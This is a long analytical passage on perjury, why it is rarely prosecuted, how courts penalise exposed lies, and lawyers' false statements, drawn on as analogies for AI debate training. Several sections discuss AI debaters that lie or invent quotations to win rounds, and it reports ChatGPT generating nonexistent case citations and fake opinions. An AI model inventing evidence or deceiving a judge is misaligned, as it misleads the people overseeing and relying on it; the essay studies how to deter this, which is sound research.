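Official policy does not explain the low numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury And False Declarations Before Grand Jury Or Court*, an archived manual for federal prosecutors, passes on a recommendation that perjurers be "vigorously prosecuted".

The main legal obstacle is proving that the witness knew the statement was false. Under English law, the *Perjury Act 1911* also covers a witness who wilfully makes a material statement that they do not believe to be true, but the prosecutor still has to prove what was in the witness's mind. A witness who falsely claims to have forgotten is especially safe from prosecution. Cooter and Emons quote the legal scholar Franklin Zimring, who observed in 1999 that judges and juries discount this "convenient amnesia" but that few such witnesses face charges.

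American courts also interpret a witness's words strictly, as in Bronston's case. Cooter and Emons attribute the scarcity of prosecutions to this and the need to prove intent. In 1973, a British committee of jurists also found few prosecutions compared with the number of clear cases of perjury. It added that some testimony misleading enough to influence a verdict did not meet the definition of perjury.

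Corroboration rules like the one in the older federal statute still apply elsewhere. In England and Wales, section 13 of the 1911 Act bars a conviction based solely on one witness's evidence that the statement was false.

Prosecutors also have other priorities. When a jury convicts a defendant despite the defendant's false testimony, the prosecutor may see little point in a second trial. TRAC, a research group that obtains government records, has documented a wider shift in federal effort. Its report *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) shows that white-collar prosecutions fell from 10,269 in the 1994 financial year to 4,332 in 2024. In 2025, FBI field offices told agents to spend about a third of their time on immigration enforcement.

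The white-collar category is mainly fraud, so these figures are only indirect evidence about perjury. Priorities still explain the decline since 1995 better than the law does, because the requirement to prove intent and the strict reading of testimony were in place well before then. The legal rules explain why the numbers were low to begin with.

The people whom prosecutors do charge are unusual. Cooter and Emons identify several patterns:

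- The government cannot prove the underlying crime. The United States never convicted the former diplomat Alger Hiss of spying, but it did convict him of perjury.
- A public official lies repeatedly or emphatically.
- There is clear proof that a witness in a civil suit lied for gain. One surgeon had repeatedly inflated his credentials as an expert witness, a lie that anyone could check.

*Kansas jury finds former county prosecutor guilty of perjury* (Smith, 2026) reports that a state court jury convicted Linus Thuston, a former county attorney, of lying under oath about why he had met a woman alone at night. The state had earlier agreed not to pursue more serious charges in return for his guilty pleas to two financial misdemeanours.

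Of the 14 federal perjury defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2025, 13 pleaded guilty, one had the charge dismissed, and none went to trial. The 93% conviction rate is the same as for all federal defendants, so perjury is apparently no harder to prove than other crimes once prosecutors charge it. They presumably choose cases where the evidence is overwhelming.

### Attempts to measure the lies

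A 1954 study by Arthur and Reid, quoted by Cooter and Emons, used lie-detector results to estimate how often parties lied in their testimony. Some judges of the Chicago Municipal Court had been using lie-detector tests for 16 years to help them decide cases. Over six years, the laboratory of John E. Reid and Associates examined the parties in 312 disputed paternity cases and concluded that 93% of those tested had lied in some respect when they testified about their sexual relationship.

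The figure rests only on the examiners' judgement, which is a weakness because a lie detector can mistake nervousness for deceit. But false alarms would lower it substantially only if the examiners wrongly flagged almost all of the honest people. If the test caught every liar and wrongly flagged half of the honest people, the true rate of lying would still be 86%.

The choice of cases and the definition of lying are bigger problems. The cases were disputes about sex between two people with opposing interests, and judges had sent them to a laboratory because they were hard to resolve. The study also counted a man's false denial of any intercourse the same as a woman's exaggeration of how often it had happened. The 93% figure therefore can't be applied to witnesses in general, or even to the facts that decided these cases.

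In a survey by researchers funded by Angelo State University in Texas, people reported perjury in 29.9% of interactions with legal personnel. Such reports depend on memory and candour, and they miss any lie the respondent didn't know about. People also talk to police officers and lawyers without taking an oath, so some of these lies may not legally have been perjury.

In the laboratory task, 54% of participants behaved in ways that the researchers considered similar to perjury, and paying them made no difference. The researchers adapted a well-known design in which people mark their own test, shred the answer sheet and then report their score. Because shredding the sheet makes exposure look impossible, the result may indicate how many people lie when they see no risk of being caught, but a witness facing cross-examination does run that risk.

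Counting contradictions between witnesses would not show how many lies were told either, because one witness may be mistaken, as honest witnesses to a car crash often are. Cooter and Emons leave out this possibility in writing that when factual witnesses give opposite testimony, one of them is lying.

### Police testimony

Police officers testify often and sometimes have a strong reason to lie. If an officer finds drugs through an illegal search, a judge may exclude them at a suppression hearing, where the court decides whether the police obtained the evidence lawfully. An officer who testifies honestly about the search can lose the evidence and perhaps the case. Like the debater with the weak case, the officer has little to lose by lying.

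The Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York City Police Department, reported in 1994 that falsification was common enough for officers to have their own word for it, "testilying". Foley (2000) notes in *Police Perjury* that the commission's report rarely used the word "perjury". Cooter and Emons describe officers who lied for convenience. When a colleague who had seen an event was off duty on the day of the trial, they claimed to have seen it themselves. Such a lie would be hard to expose in cross-examination, since everything in the account might be true except who saw it.

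In 1994, the authorities arrested 33 officers and sergeants from one Manhattan precinct for crimes that included robbing drug dealers, planting drugs on suspects and lying about arrests in reports, affidavits and testimony. Foley reports that courts set aside 125 sentences as a result. The original proceedings had not prevented these convictions, although any defendants who pleaded guilty would have had no chance to cross-examine the officers at trial.

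Corruption investigators look where they already suspect misconduct, so the commission's findings cannot give a rate for the whole force. Foley, a doctoral researcher, surveyed 508 New York officers to find out what might lead them to commit perjury. He first interviewed more than 100 officers and held a discussion with six others to identify nine features of an arrest that might matter. Each officer in the survey then judged 24 short descriptions of arrests in which these features varied.

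This design can separate the effects of different factors, such as the type of crime and the suspect's behaviour, and it does not require officers to confess to anything they have done. But it measures officers' judgements about imaginary arrests, not how often they lie in court. Officers might also have answered cautiously because their own department had authorised the survey. Foley expected some to give every arrest the same rating, and he added a questionnaire to detect people who describe themselves as implausibly virtuous.

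Myron Orfield got closer to a rate in research published in 1992, for which he interviewed judges, prosecutors and public defenders in Chicago's felony courts. Their estimates of how often officers lied at suppression hearings ranged from roughly 20% to 50%. Even prosecutors admitted there was a problem, though the officers were their own witnesses. But these were impressions from one city, with no independent check on which officers had lied, and people who work in the same courthouse may repeat the same stories.

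Some of Orfield's interviewees also said that judges admitted evidence even when they did not believe the officer, especially in cases that attracted publicity. If so, someone noticed these lies and the judge recognised them, but exposure brought no penalty for the officer's side.

### Lies behind wrongful convictions

Exonerations offer firmer proof that testimony was false, because someone has reopened the case. The National Registry of Exonerations collects American cases in which the authorities have cleared a convicted person. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists perjury or another false accusation in 106 cases, 72% of that year's exonerations. This category is wider than perjury, since a false accusation need not be made under oath.

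Perjury by officials is a narrower category. According to the Registry's report on 2025, quoted by Levy (2026) in *April 29; National Registry*, 70 exonerations, or 72% of the year's total, involved official misconduct. Officials committed perjury in 30 of these cases and knowingly allowed someone else's perjured testimony in ten. The counts overlap because most of the cases involved more than one type of misconduct.

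The falsehoods often stood for many years. MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, reports that the people exonerated in 2024 had lost 1,980 years to prison, an average of about 13.5 years each. A falsehood can also last longer than the prison term it causes. A Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary in 1998 after a neighbour said he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. Townsend left prison in 2007 but did not receive a full pardon until 2025.

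The neighbour was the burglar. The truth came out years after the trial, when he met Townsend in prison and admitted naming him to confuse the police. Raymond Gaines, convicted of murder in Boston in 1976, spent nearly 45 years in prison. A court overturned his convictions in 2022 after two prosecution witnesses took back their testimony and new evidence of a detective's misconduct emerged.

These cases show that trials can miss lies, with terrible consequences, but they cannot show how often, because exonerations are not a random sample of trials. A case reaches the Registry only if the court convicted the defendant, so the Registry leaves out every lie that the jury saw through and every lie that helped a guilty person go free. Someone must also have investigated, usually years later, and enough evidence must have survived. Both are much more likely after a murder conviction than after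 a fine for a minor offence.

The same exoneration figures can be consistent with very different rates of correcting convictions that rested on a lie, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100,000 convictions lead to 14 exonerations, and that ten of these, or 71%, involve a lie. If 1,000 of the convictions rested on a lie, the authorities have corrected one in 100 of those; if 20,000 did, they have corrected one in 2,000.

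### Witnesses whom the court disbelieves but nobody charges

Low prosecution numbers don't show that witnesses can lie almost without risk, because perjury statistics omit lies that fail at trial but never lead to a charge. When a jury convicts a defendant who denied the crime under oath, it has usually rejected the denial. As Zimring points out, nobody expects the prosecutor to follow up with a perjury charge.

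A witness with a stake in the case therefore faces two separate risks. Let *q* be the chance that the court disbelieves a lie and the liar loses the case, and *r* the chance of a prosecution that costs the liar *F*, on the scale where winning is worth 1. As before, *v* is the chance of winning with a lie that the court believes and *w* the chance of winning honestly. Lying pays when

(1 − *q*)*v* − *rF* > *w*

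Suppose the chance of prosecution is one in 10,000 and a perjury conviction would be as bad as losing 100 cases. Then *rF* is only 0.01. The chance of disbelief needed to deter lying falls from 37.5% to 36.3% for the party with the good case (*w* = 0.5, *v* = 0.8), and from 83% to 82% for the party with the weak case (*w* = 0.1, *v* = 0.6). If prosecution is this unlikely, almost all deterrence has to come from the risk that the court will not believe the lie.

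However, people respond to the risk they perceive, and a witness may never have seen the statistics. If a witness believed that the chance of prosecution was 1%, the expected penalty for lying would equal the value of winning the case, and telling the truth would be the better choice even if the court were certain to believe the lie. A solemn oath and a few well-publicised convictions might therefore deter lying more than the actual risk would justify, at least among people who rarely go to court. Police officers who testify every month probably judge the risk more accurately.

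Verdicts can't supply the missing value of *q*, because juries don't say which statements they disbelieved and may reject honest testimony as well as lies. In 1998, Lord Rawlinson asked the British government how often prosecutors had charged convicted defendants, or alibi witnesses whom juries had disbelieved, with perjury or similar offences. The reply gave only overall totals (Hansard, 1998). Even a full answer would have left out the lies that juries believed.

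None of these sources captures lies that the threat of exposure prevented. The transcript looks the same whether a witness considered lying and decided against it or never considered it. The fall in federal perjury defendants from 110 to 10 could in principle mean that fewer witnesses lie, but nothing else in the records suggests this. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare people who face different risks of exposure and know which of them lied.

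## What an exposed lie costs a witness or a party

If prosecutors almost never charge lying witnesses, the penalty for an exposed lie depends mainly on what the court does to the liar's own case. Under the caught-lie rule, the liar loses the whole case. Some legal rules come close to this, while others let the court find for a liar whose main case is sound. Making liars lose the whole case gives people more reason to be honest, but it leads to a wrong verdict whenever the liar's main case is true.

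### False in one thing

The maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". In its strict form, a court that catches a witness in a deliberate lie must disregard the rest of that witness's testimony. In *The Santissima Trinidad*, a US Supreme Court case of 1822, Justice Joseph Story considered courts bound to apply the maxim when a witness is wrong about something that nobody could easily be mistaken about, such as their country of birth. This limit lowers the risk of punishing an honest mistake.

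American courts now generally let jurors decide whether to apply the maxim. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the standard American treatise on evidence, thought this optional version unnecessary because jurors are already free to disbelieve a witness.

Even the strict maxim is milder than the caught-lie rule, because it removes only the lying witness's testimony. Suppose an injured cyclist lies about having working lights, but a camera recorded the driver going through a red signal. The cyclist would lose under the caught-lie rule, while a court following the maxim would ignore the cyclist's testimony and could still find the driver at fault from the recording.

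A debate judge could follow the maxim by ignoring a lying debater's unsupported claims and keeping any evidence it can check, such as a pixel in the photograph game. The verdict would then be right more often when the liar had the better evidence. But a debater with strong evidence would risk little by adding a lie.

### Why innocent people lie

Before jurors in England can treat a defendant's lie as evidence of guilt, the judge gives them a warning known as a Lucas direction, after *R v Lucas* (1981). According to a law report in The Independent, the lie must be deliberate and concern a material issue, and the jurors must be satisfied that there was no innocent motive for it. People sometimes lie to strengthen a true case, to hide disgraceful behaviour, or out of shame. Jurors should ask "why did this defendant tell this lie", according to a judgment published by The National Archives.

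An appeal court can overturn a conviction if the judge leaves out the warning. Gary Goodway admitted lying to the police in an interview, and a jury convicted him of murder. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about what the lies could prove. Jurors may still count a lie against a defendant's general credibility.

The reasoning behind the direction is probabilistic. Suppose that 90% of guilty defendants would lie about where they were that night, and so would 30% of innocent ones, perhaps to hide an affair. A juror who thought guilt and innocence equally likely should raise the chance of guilt to 75% on learning of the lie. Automatically convicting everyone who told such a lie would then be wrong in a quarter of cases. If innocent defendants lied as often as guilty ones, the lie would not be evidence of guilt.

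Even an AI debater defending the true answer may invent a quotation to strengthen its case. How strongly an exposed lie counts as evidence against the liar's answer therefore depends on how often debaters with the true answer lie. If training has taught both sides to lie equally often, an exposed lie is no evidence of which answer is correct, and the only reason to make the liar lose is to deter lying.

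### Losing the genuine part of a claim

American judges can dismiss a lawsuit for fraud on the court, which roughly means a deliberate scheme to corrupt the court's process. In *Aoude v. Mobil Oil* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by a man who had attached a fake purchase agreement to his complaint. Courts usually require clear and convincing evidence of such a scheme, and an ordinary lie by a witness is generally not enough.

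English courts have a similar power but have been reluctant to use it against people with genuine injuries. *Genuinely injured...but still fundamentally dishonest*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, names *Summers v Fairclough Homes* (2012) as the leading authority and describes the threshold as high. DWF's *Ten Years of Section 57* (2025), a review by a firm that defends against such claims, describes the case. The claimant sought £800,000 and lied about being unable to work until video surveillance exposed him. The Supreme Court refused to strike out the claim, and he received about a tenth of what he had sought, with a penalty in legal costs.

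Parliament responded with section 57 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, which is probably the nearest thing in English law to the caught-lie rule. It applies to personal injury claims and works in four steps:

1. The court finds that the claimant is entitled to some damages.
2. The defendant asks for dismissal and shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the claimant has been "fundamentally dishonest" about the claim or a related one.
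3. The court must dismiss the whole claim, including the honest part, unless dismissal would cause the claimant substantial injustice.
4. The court records the damages it would have awarded and deducts them from any costs the claimant must pay the defendant.

Suppose a claimant deserves £50,000 for a real injury and invents another £200,000 of losses, and the defendant spends £70,000 on the case. If the court would otherwise make the claimant pay all of those costs, the claimant receives nothing and owes £20,000. An honest claim would have brought the claimant £50,000, so exposure costs the claimant £70,000. Because of the deduction in step 4, the claimant loses the larger of the genuine damages and the defendant's costs, rather than their sum.

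The lie pays only if the chance of exposure is below 200/(200 + 70), or about 74%. If the court instead let the claimant keep the genuine damages and imposed a £20,000 costs penalty, the threshold would be 91%. Section 57 therefore makes a real difference here, but it adds nothing against the boldest liars, claimants who were never injured, because they have no genuine damages to lose. They resemble the debater with a hopeless case.

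A lie must also be serious enough to count as fundamental. DWF describes the leading case on this point, *LOCOG v Sinfield* (2018), in which a volunteer injured at the London Olympics used fake invoices to claim just under £14,000 for gardening, about 40% of his claim for financial losses. The judge held that the dishonesty went to the heart of the claim, even though most of the claim was honest.

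The exception for substantial injustice rarely helps dishonest claimants. In *Williams-Henry v ABP* (2024), the judge expected it to apply mainly where the genuine claim was large, the dishonesty was not persistent or the defendant had behaved especially badly. Hill Dickinson's *Fundamental dishonesty in personal injury claims* (2025) adds that claimants must show serious consequences beyond losing the damages. Otherwise the exception would apply to every case, since every dismissal under section 57 takes away money that the claimant was owed.

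Lawyers for injured people objected that the threat would also frighten honest claimants. Their association, APIL, predicted that some would play down their symptoms or not claim at all, and that insurers would make unfounded accusations. DWF finds few examples but discusses two from 2024. In one, a court found a man called Nadeem fundamentally dishonest because of inconsistencies in his account of his injuries. Critics later questioned the judge's conduct and the failure to provide a translator. In the other, *Thakkar*, an insurer alleged fundamental dishonesty in a dispute about who had caused a road accident. The judge saw none of the usual signs of fraud, but the Court of Appeal refused to impose an extra costs penalty on the insurer. If false accusations carry so little penalty, a debater under a similar rule would have good reason to make them.

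### Whether section 57 reduced false claims

No published figures establish whether section 57 has reduced the number of false claims, and there was no good baseline for comparison. In April 2014, according to UKPOL's *Jim Fitzpatrick* (2014), a justice minister told Parliament that no figures existed on how many exaggerated or fabricated injury claims the courts struck out. The government does not collect information on fraudulent injury claims, partly because not all fraud is detected, according to a later ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The NHS is often the defendant in injury claims, but the NHS Counter Fraud Authority holds no count of section 57 defences either, according to its *Request regarding the Use of Section 57 Criminal Justice and Courts Act* (2023).

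The total number of claims is a poor measure of whether section 57 deters dishonesty. DWF reports that claims against employers fell steeply after 2014–15, while road accident claims rose for several years. But changes to the costs rules also affected how many people claimed, including one in 2013 that means most losing claimants no longer have to pay the winning defendant's costs. DWF concludes that the effect of section 57 is hard to separate from the effects of these changes. It also notes that the state benefits recovered from compensation payments have risen every year, which it takes as a sign that the law has not deterred seriously injured people from claiming. These figures also provide no evidence that the law has deterred people from making large false claims.

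Counts of exposed liars are ambiguous too. DAC Beachcroft, another firm that acts for defendants, saw judges hesitate at first to make findings of fundamental dishonesty, then make more of them over the years. The increase could be due to more lying, better investigation or judges becoming more willing to use the new power. Estimates of undetected fraud are disputed, and the Law Gazette reported that injury lawyers challenged the government's figures and called for independent research.

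Large false claims still reach court. In November 2026 a High Court judge condemned the "scandalous" waste of public resources by a man who had fabricated a £7 million injury claim, according to Legal Futures' *Judge attacks dishonest claimant's "scandalous" behaviour* (2026). One case cannot show how many other people the law deterred.

### A lie that proved irrelevant

Insurance law has long had a rule like section 57. A policyholder who exaggerates a claim loses all of it, including the genuine part. In *Versloot Dredging BV and another v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the same should happen when the whole claim is genuine but the policyholder lies to support it.

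In January 2010 the cargo ship *DC Merwestone* left Klaipeda, Lithuania, carrying scrap iron. The crew had failed to close a valve after using the fire hoses to clear ice, and seawater flooded the engine room and ruined the main engine. The owners claimed about €3.2 million. Chris Kornet, who worked for the ship's managers, had a theory that an alarm had sounded at noon but the crew could not investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. He thought this plausible, but he falsely told the insurers' solicitors that he had heard it from the crew. He was frustrated by the delay in payment and wanted to draw attention away from the condition of the ship.

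The trial judge found that the insurers owed the money whether or not the alarm had sounded. He still ruled that the lie forfeited the claim, as he understood the law to require, but called the result "disproportionately harsh". The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, but the Supreme Court reversed it four to one.

Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, accepted that forfeiture exists to deter fraud, since a policyholder who exaggerates a claim would otherwise gain if the lie worked and lose nothing if it failed. But he reasoned that a policyholder who lies to support a valid claim gains only what the insurer already owes, so "the lie is dishonest, but the claim is not". A court should therefore judge whether the lie mattered by the facts as finally established.

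Lord Hughes added that exposed liars lose a good deal even without forfeiture. Courts stop believing them, often even when they tell the truth, and order them to pay costs. Their insurer will probably end the policy, and other insurers may refuse to cover them or charge them more. Lord Clarke asked whether a policyholder who withdrew a lie a week after telling it should still forfeit the claim.

Lord Mance dissented, defending a view he had set out as an appeal judge in 2002. He objected that the majority were judging the lie with hindsight. People usually lie because they fear that their claim is weak, and if nobody discovers the lie, the insurer may pay a bad claim without learning that it was bad. He thought the majority's rule would let people lie "with virtual impunity". He would have made claimants forfeit a claim if the lie, when told, significantly improved their prospects. He also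 argued that if the penalties Lord Hughes listed were enough to deter lies, forfeiture would be unnecessary for exaggerated claims too.

An Australian case that Lord Sumption discussed illustrates Lord Mance's point. A woman's son damaged her car while driving it. She wrongly believed that her policy did not cover him, so she said that thieves had been driving. The court allowed the insurer to refuse payment even though her claim was valid.

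The disagreement turns largely on how sure the claimant is. Let *g* be the probability, as the claimant sees it, that the claim is valid, and let *k* be the other costs of exposure, as a fraction of the claim. Suppose that an undetected lie always secures payment and that an honest claimant is paid only if the claim is valid. If exposure forfeits the claim, lying pays when

*p* < (1 − *g*)/(1 + *k*)

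If an exposed liar with a valid claim still gets paid, lying pays when

*p* < (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *k*)

The table shows the chance of exposure needed to deter lying when *k* is 0.1.

| Claimant's estimate that the claim is valid | With forfeiture | Without forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 33% |
| 80% | 18% | 67% |
| 50% | 45% | 83% |

Lord Sumption's argument fits the first row, where a lie can only speed up payment. Lord Mance was thinking of the other rows, where forfeiture makes a large difference. But if claimants who put their chances at 80% are right, four in five of the exposed liars in that row have valid claims, and forfeiture would deprive them of money their insurers owe them.

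Letting valid claims survive does not fully remove this conflict. Lord Toulson observed that a party who lies to improve a good case can destroy their own credibility, and he thought such lies were probably the most common cause of wrongful convictions. Losing credibility deters lying partly because it makes the court more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

None of the judges had evidence about how people would respond. Lord Sumption wrote that courts can rarely measure such effects and rely instead on moral values and "judicial instincts about the motivation of rational beings". Lord Toulson noted the lack of evidence on how often people lie to support valid claims or how different penalties affect them. He doubted that knowing about the judgment would lead people with valid claims to lie. Insurers can try to restore the penalty by contract, though *Insurance*, a note on the case by the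 law firm CMS, warns that courts may find such clauses unreasonable.

All five judges treated forfeiture as not applying to lies told after a lawsuit has begun. Lord Clarke and Lord Hughes thought it would be disproportionate for a claimant to lose a valid claim for telling one lie under pressure in the witness box. Under the caught-lie rule, a debater caught in one lie loses even with a valid case.

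Such harshness is easier to justify in training AI debaters than in court. When a court reaches a wrong verdict, a real person loses money or liberty, while a wrong verdict in a practice debate matters mainly through what the debaters learn from it. Lord Mance's argument that a rule should be judged by its effect on all claims, including those that never reach trial, is therefore stronger for training. But if the debater with the true answer loses for lying, training also rewards its opponent for defending a false answer.

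### A longer sentence for lying at trial

American federal courts can punish a defendant's lie without letting it decide the verdict. If a jury convicts a defendant who lied on the witness stand, the judge increases the sentence for the original crime. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this was constitutional in *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993).

Prosecutors charged Sharon Dunnigan with conspiring to distribute cocaine, and five witnesses described her part in it. She was the only defence witness and denied everything. The prosecution then called a man who said he had bought crack cocaine from her while law enforcement officers monitored the sale. After the jury convicted her, the judge found that she had lied about material matters and raised her offence level on the federal sentencing scale from 22 to 24. He sentenced her to 51 months, the bottom of the new range, whereas the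 old range started at 41 months.

If avoiding those 41 months counts as a win, the extra ten months are a penalty of about a quarter of a win (*F* = 0.24). For a defendant with the weak case used earlier (*w* = 0.1, *v* = 0.6), this lowers the chance of exposure needed to deter lying from 83% to about 60%. But a guilty defendant who expects the jury to convict anyone who stays silent may still lie.

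The appeals court had struck down the increase in Dunnigan's case. It feared that judges would impose it on every defendant who testified and was convicted, which would place an "intolerable burden" on the right to testify. Even an honest defendant might then stay silent.

Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that a conviction alone does not prove perjury. A defendant may be confused or misremember, or may testify truthfully about acting in self-defence but fail to persuade the jury. If the defendant objects to the sentence increase, the judge must review the evidence and make independent findings on every element of perjury. Kennedy accepted that judges would sometimes get this wrong, but considered that risk unavoidable in any system that relies on sworn testimony. He added that the threat of punishment helps defendants, because it makes their testimony more believable.

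This safeguard is weakest for an innocent defendant who truthfully denies the crime and is wrongly convicted, because the evidence that misled the jury may also persuade the judge that the denial was a lie. In Dunnigan's case, the judge's finding was brief and relied partly on the jury's verdict, though the Supreme Court thought too many witnesses had contradicted Dunnigan for her to have been simply mistaken. Feinstein (1993), in *United States v. Dunnigan and Sentence Enhancements for Perjury*, accepted that the sentence increase might be constitutional but called it unnecessary.

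The *Dunnigan* opinion gives no figures on how often judges impose the increase. The US Department of Justice, in its *Criminal Resource Manual 1761 Perjury Cases Sentencing Issues*, tells prosecutors to ask for it when a defendant commits perjury at trial, so it is presumably more common than a separate perjury charge. Even a total of all increases under the guideline would not show how often judges impose it for perjury, because the guideline also covers other ways of obstructing justice. Federal trials are rare, and only defendants who testify and are convicted can receive the increase for lying at one, so it can affect only a small share of defendants.

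A debate could use the same arrangement by having the judge name the winner on the merits and then deduct points for any exposed lie. A debater with the true answer would still win the round but would score less for having lied. The American version punishes only defendants who lose, because a defendant whose lie leads to an acquittal has no sentence to increase. A debate could avoid this gap by deducting points from winners too.

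## Lawyers' false statements and the case of invented citations

Sharon Dunnigan received a longer sentence because she lied under oath. Perjury law does not cover what lawyers tell the judge in argument, so professional rules and the court's power to punish bad filings have to deter them from lying.

### What an advocate may argue

A lawyer may argue for a position they doubt. According to the D.C. Bar's commentary on the local rule, an advocate "does not vouch for the evidence" because weighing it is the court's job. But a lawyer who personally asserts a fact must know it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

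The main limits come from Model Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA), which states adopt with variations. Under Nebraska's version, the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, a lawyer must not knowingly:

- make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or leave uncorrected a false statement of material fact or law that they made earlier;
- keep quiet about a binding legal authority that directly contradicts the client's position and that the other side has missed;
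- offer evidence that they know is false.

If a lawyer learns that a client or a witness they called has given false material evidence, the lawyer must take reasonable steps to correct it, including telling the court if necessary. According to the ABA's *II. Candor in Context* (2016), the ban on false statements covered only material ones until 2002.

The second duty, to disclose adverse precedent, goes further than the caught-lie rule, because a lawyer who hides a precedent may have said nothing false. But it applies only to law, so lawyers can still select the facts that suit them. The word "knowingly" leaves another gap, since a lawyer can avoid knowledge by asking the client few questions. The English barristers' code closes part of this gap by forbidding barristers to mislead the court recklessly as well as knowingly.

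English barristers can defend a client who has privately confessed. They may question the prosecution's witnesses and argue that the prosecution has not proved its case, but they may not suggest that someone else committed the crime. This can be enough to win a criminal trial, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. Neither side bears that burden in an AI debate, so a debater assigned the wrong answer would find it harder to win just by challenging the other side's case.

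### Twenty-one days to withdraw a filing

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as the reference site Florida Justice summarises it, anyone who presents a paper to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are warranted and its factual claims have evidence behind them. A lawyer who presents a baseless claim without looking into it breaks the rule even if they sincerely believe the claim, so no one has to prove that the lawyer lied.

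From 1983 to 1993, judges had to impose a sanction for every violation. Amendments in 1993 left sanctions to the judge's discretion and created a "safe harbor". A party seeking sanctions must now send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the motion cannot be filed.

A right to withdraw could remove the deterrent to lying altogether. Suppose a debater could take back any lie its opponent exposed and carry on as if it had argued honestly. If *p* is the chance of exposure, *v* the chance of winning with an unexposed lie, and *w* the chance of winning honestly, a debater who lied would win with probability (1 − *p*)*v* + *pw*. This is higher than *w* whenever an unexposed lie helps at all. Even with a 90% chance of exposure, the debater with the good case would win 53% of its rounds if it lied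 and 50% if it were honest.

A lawyer who withdraws a false claim under Rule 11's 21-day safe harbor still gives the opponent a reason to distrust the lawyer's other claims, and a judge who notices the problem can begin sanctions proceedings without the 21-day wait. The safe harbor also encourages corrections. Critics of the older rule complained that it discouraged lawyers from dropping claims they had found to be baseless.

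Most judges saw little change in groundless litigation after 1993. Shapard, Cort and colleagues surveyed federal judges and trial lawyers in 1995 for *Report of a Survey*. Of the judges, 68% said groundless litigation was as much of a problem as before, 14% said it was a smaller one and 9% a larger one. Lawyers who mainly represented defendants gave similar answers. Still, 32% of judges wanted a stronger deterrent, even if it also discouraged some good claims.

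Ten years later, Rauma and Willging surveyed 278 judges for *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (2005). Among those appointed before 1992, 45% said the safe harbor had reduced Rule 11 activity and 5% said it had increased it. About 7% of all the judges surveyed said groundless litigation had become a larger problem.

So weakening the threat apparently did not lead to a large increase in baseless suits. But these were judges' impressions, and a baseless suit may not contain a lie. The drop in Rule 11 activity is also ambiguous, because lawyers may have quietly withdrawn bad filings or their opponents may have stopped complaining about them.

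### Documents the other side has never seen

Before an American civil trial, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. An opponent who doesn't know a document exists cannot easily complain that it is missing.

*Qualcomm v. Broadcom* shows how such a document can come to light. In 2005 the chip company Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom over two video-compression patents. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had given up the right to enforce them by helping to develop an industry standard without disclosing them. Qualcomm denied taking part while the standard was under development.

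While preparing a witness during the trial in January 2007, one of Qualcomm's lawyers found an email from the standards group's mailing list on the witness's computer. A search turned up 21 such emails, which the legal team did not hand over. When the witness testified, Broadcom's lawyer asked whether she had received emails from the list, and she admitted that she had. After the trial, Qualcomm produced more than 46,000 relevant documents that it had not disclosed before.

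The court ordered Qualcomm to pay more than $8 million in legal fees and held the patents unenforceable, though an appeals court later narrowed that ruling. A magistrate judge also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers, but in 2010, after further hearings, she imposed no sanctions because she found that they had not acted in bad faith.

Broadcom might never have learned of the emails if Qualcomm had called a different witness or Broadcom's lawyer had asked a different question. Nobody can count the cases in which such evidence stayed hidden. The penalties can therefore be heavy. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, but the New York City Bar Association (2023) quotes a list of Rule 37 sanctions that includes treating disputed facts as proved, striking out a defence and entering judgment against the offender, which is close to the caught-lie rule.

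### Citations to cases that do not exist

Invented citations are much easier to expose, since the opponent has the brief and can look up every case in it. If easy checking deters false statements, it should deter these. Language models have provided something like a natural test of this since 2023, because they can produce convincing citations to cases that never existed.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the lawyers stood by the cases when the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged them, and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also made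 them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive.

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database listed 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

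Some of this growth came from Charlotin finding older decisions, but the number of new decisions also rose steeply. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted four American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

More recently, though, the number of cases has fallen. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools.

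Part of the decline may be due to delays in finding decisions. If cases were spread evenly through the second quarter, about 1,630 of those listed in November date from before 17 May. The database held 1,455 on that date, so Charlotin had yet to find about a tenth of them. A similar delay now could explain the drop between the second and third quarters, though probably not all of the drop in the fourth.

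### Who finds the fakes

Charlotin's database has no column for who found each error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out the fakes and judges sometimes find them.

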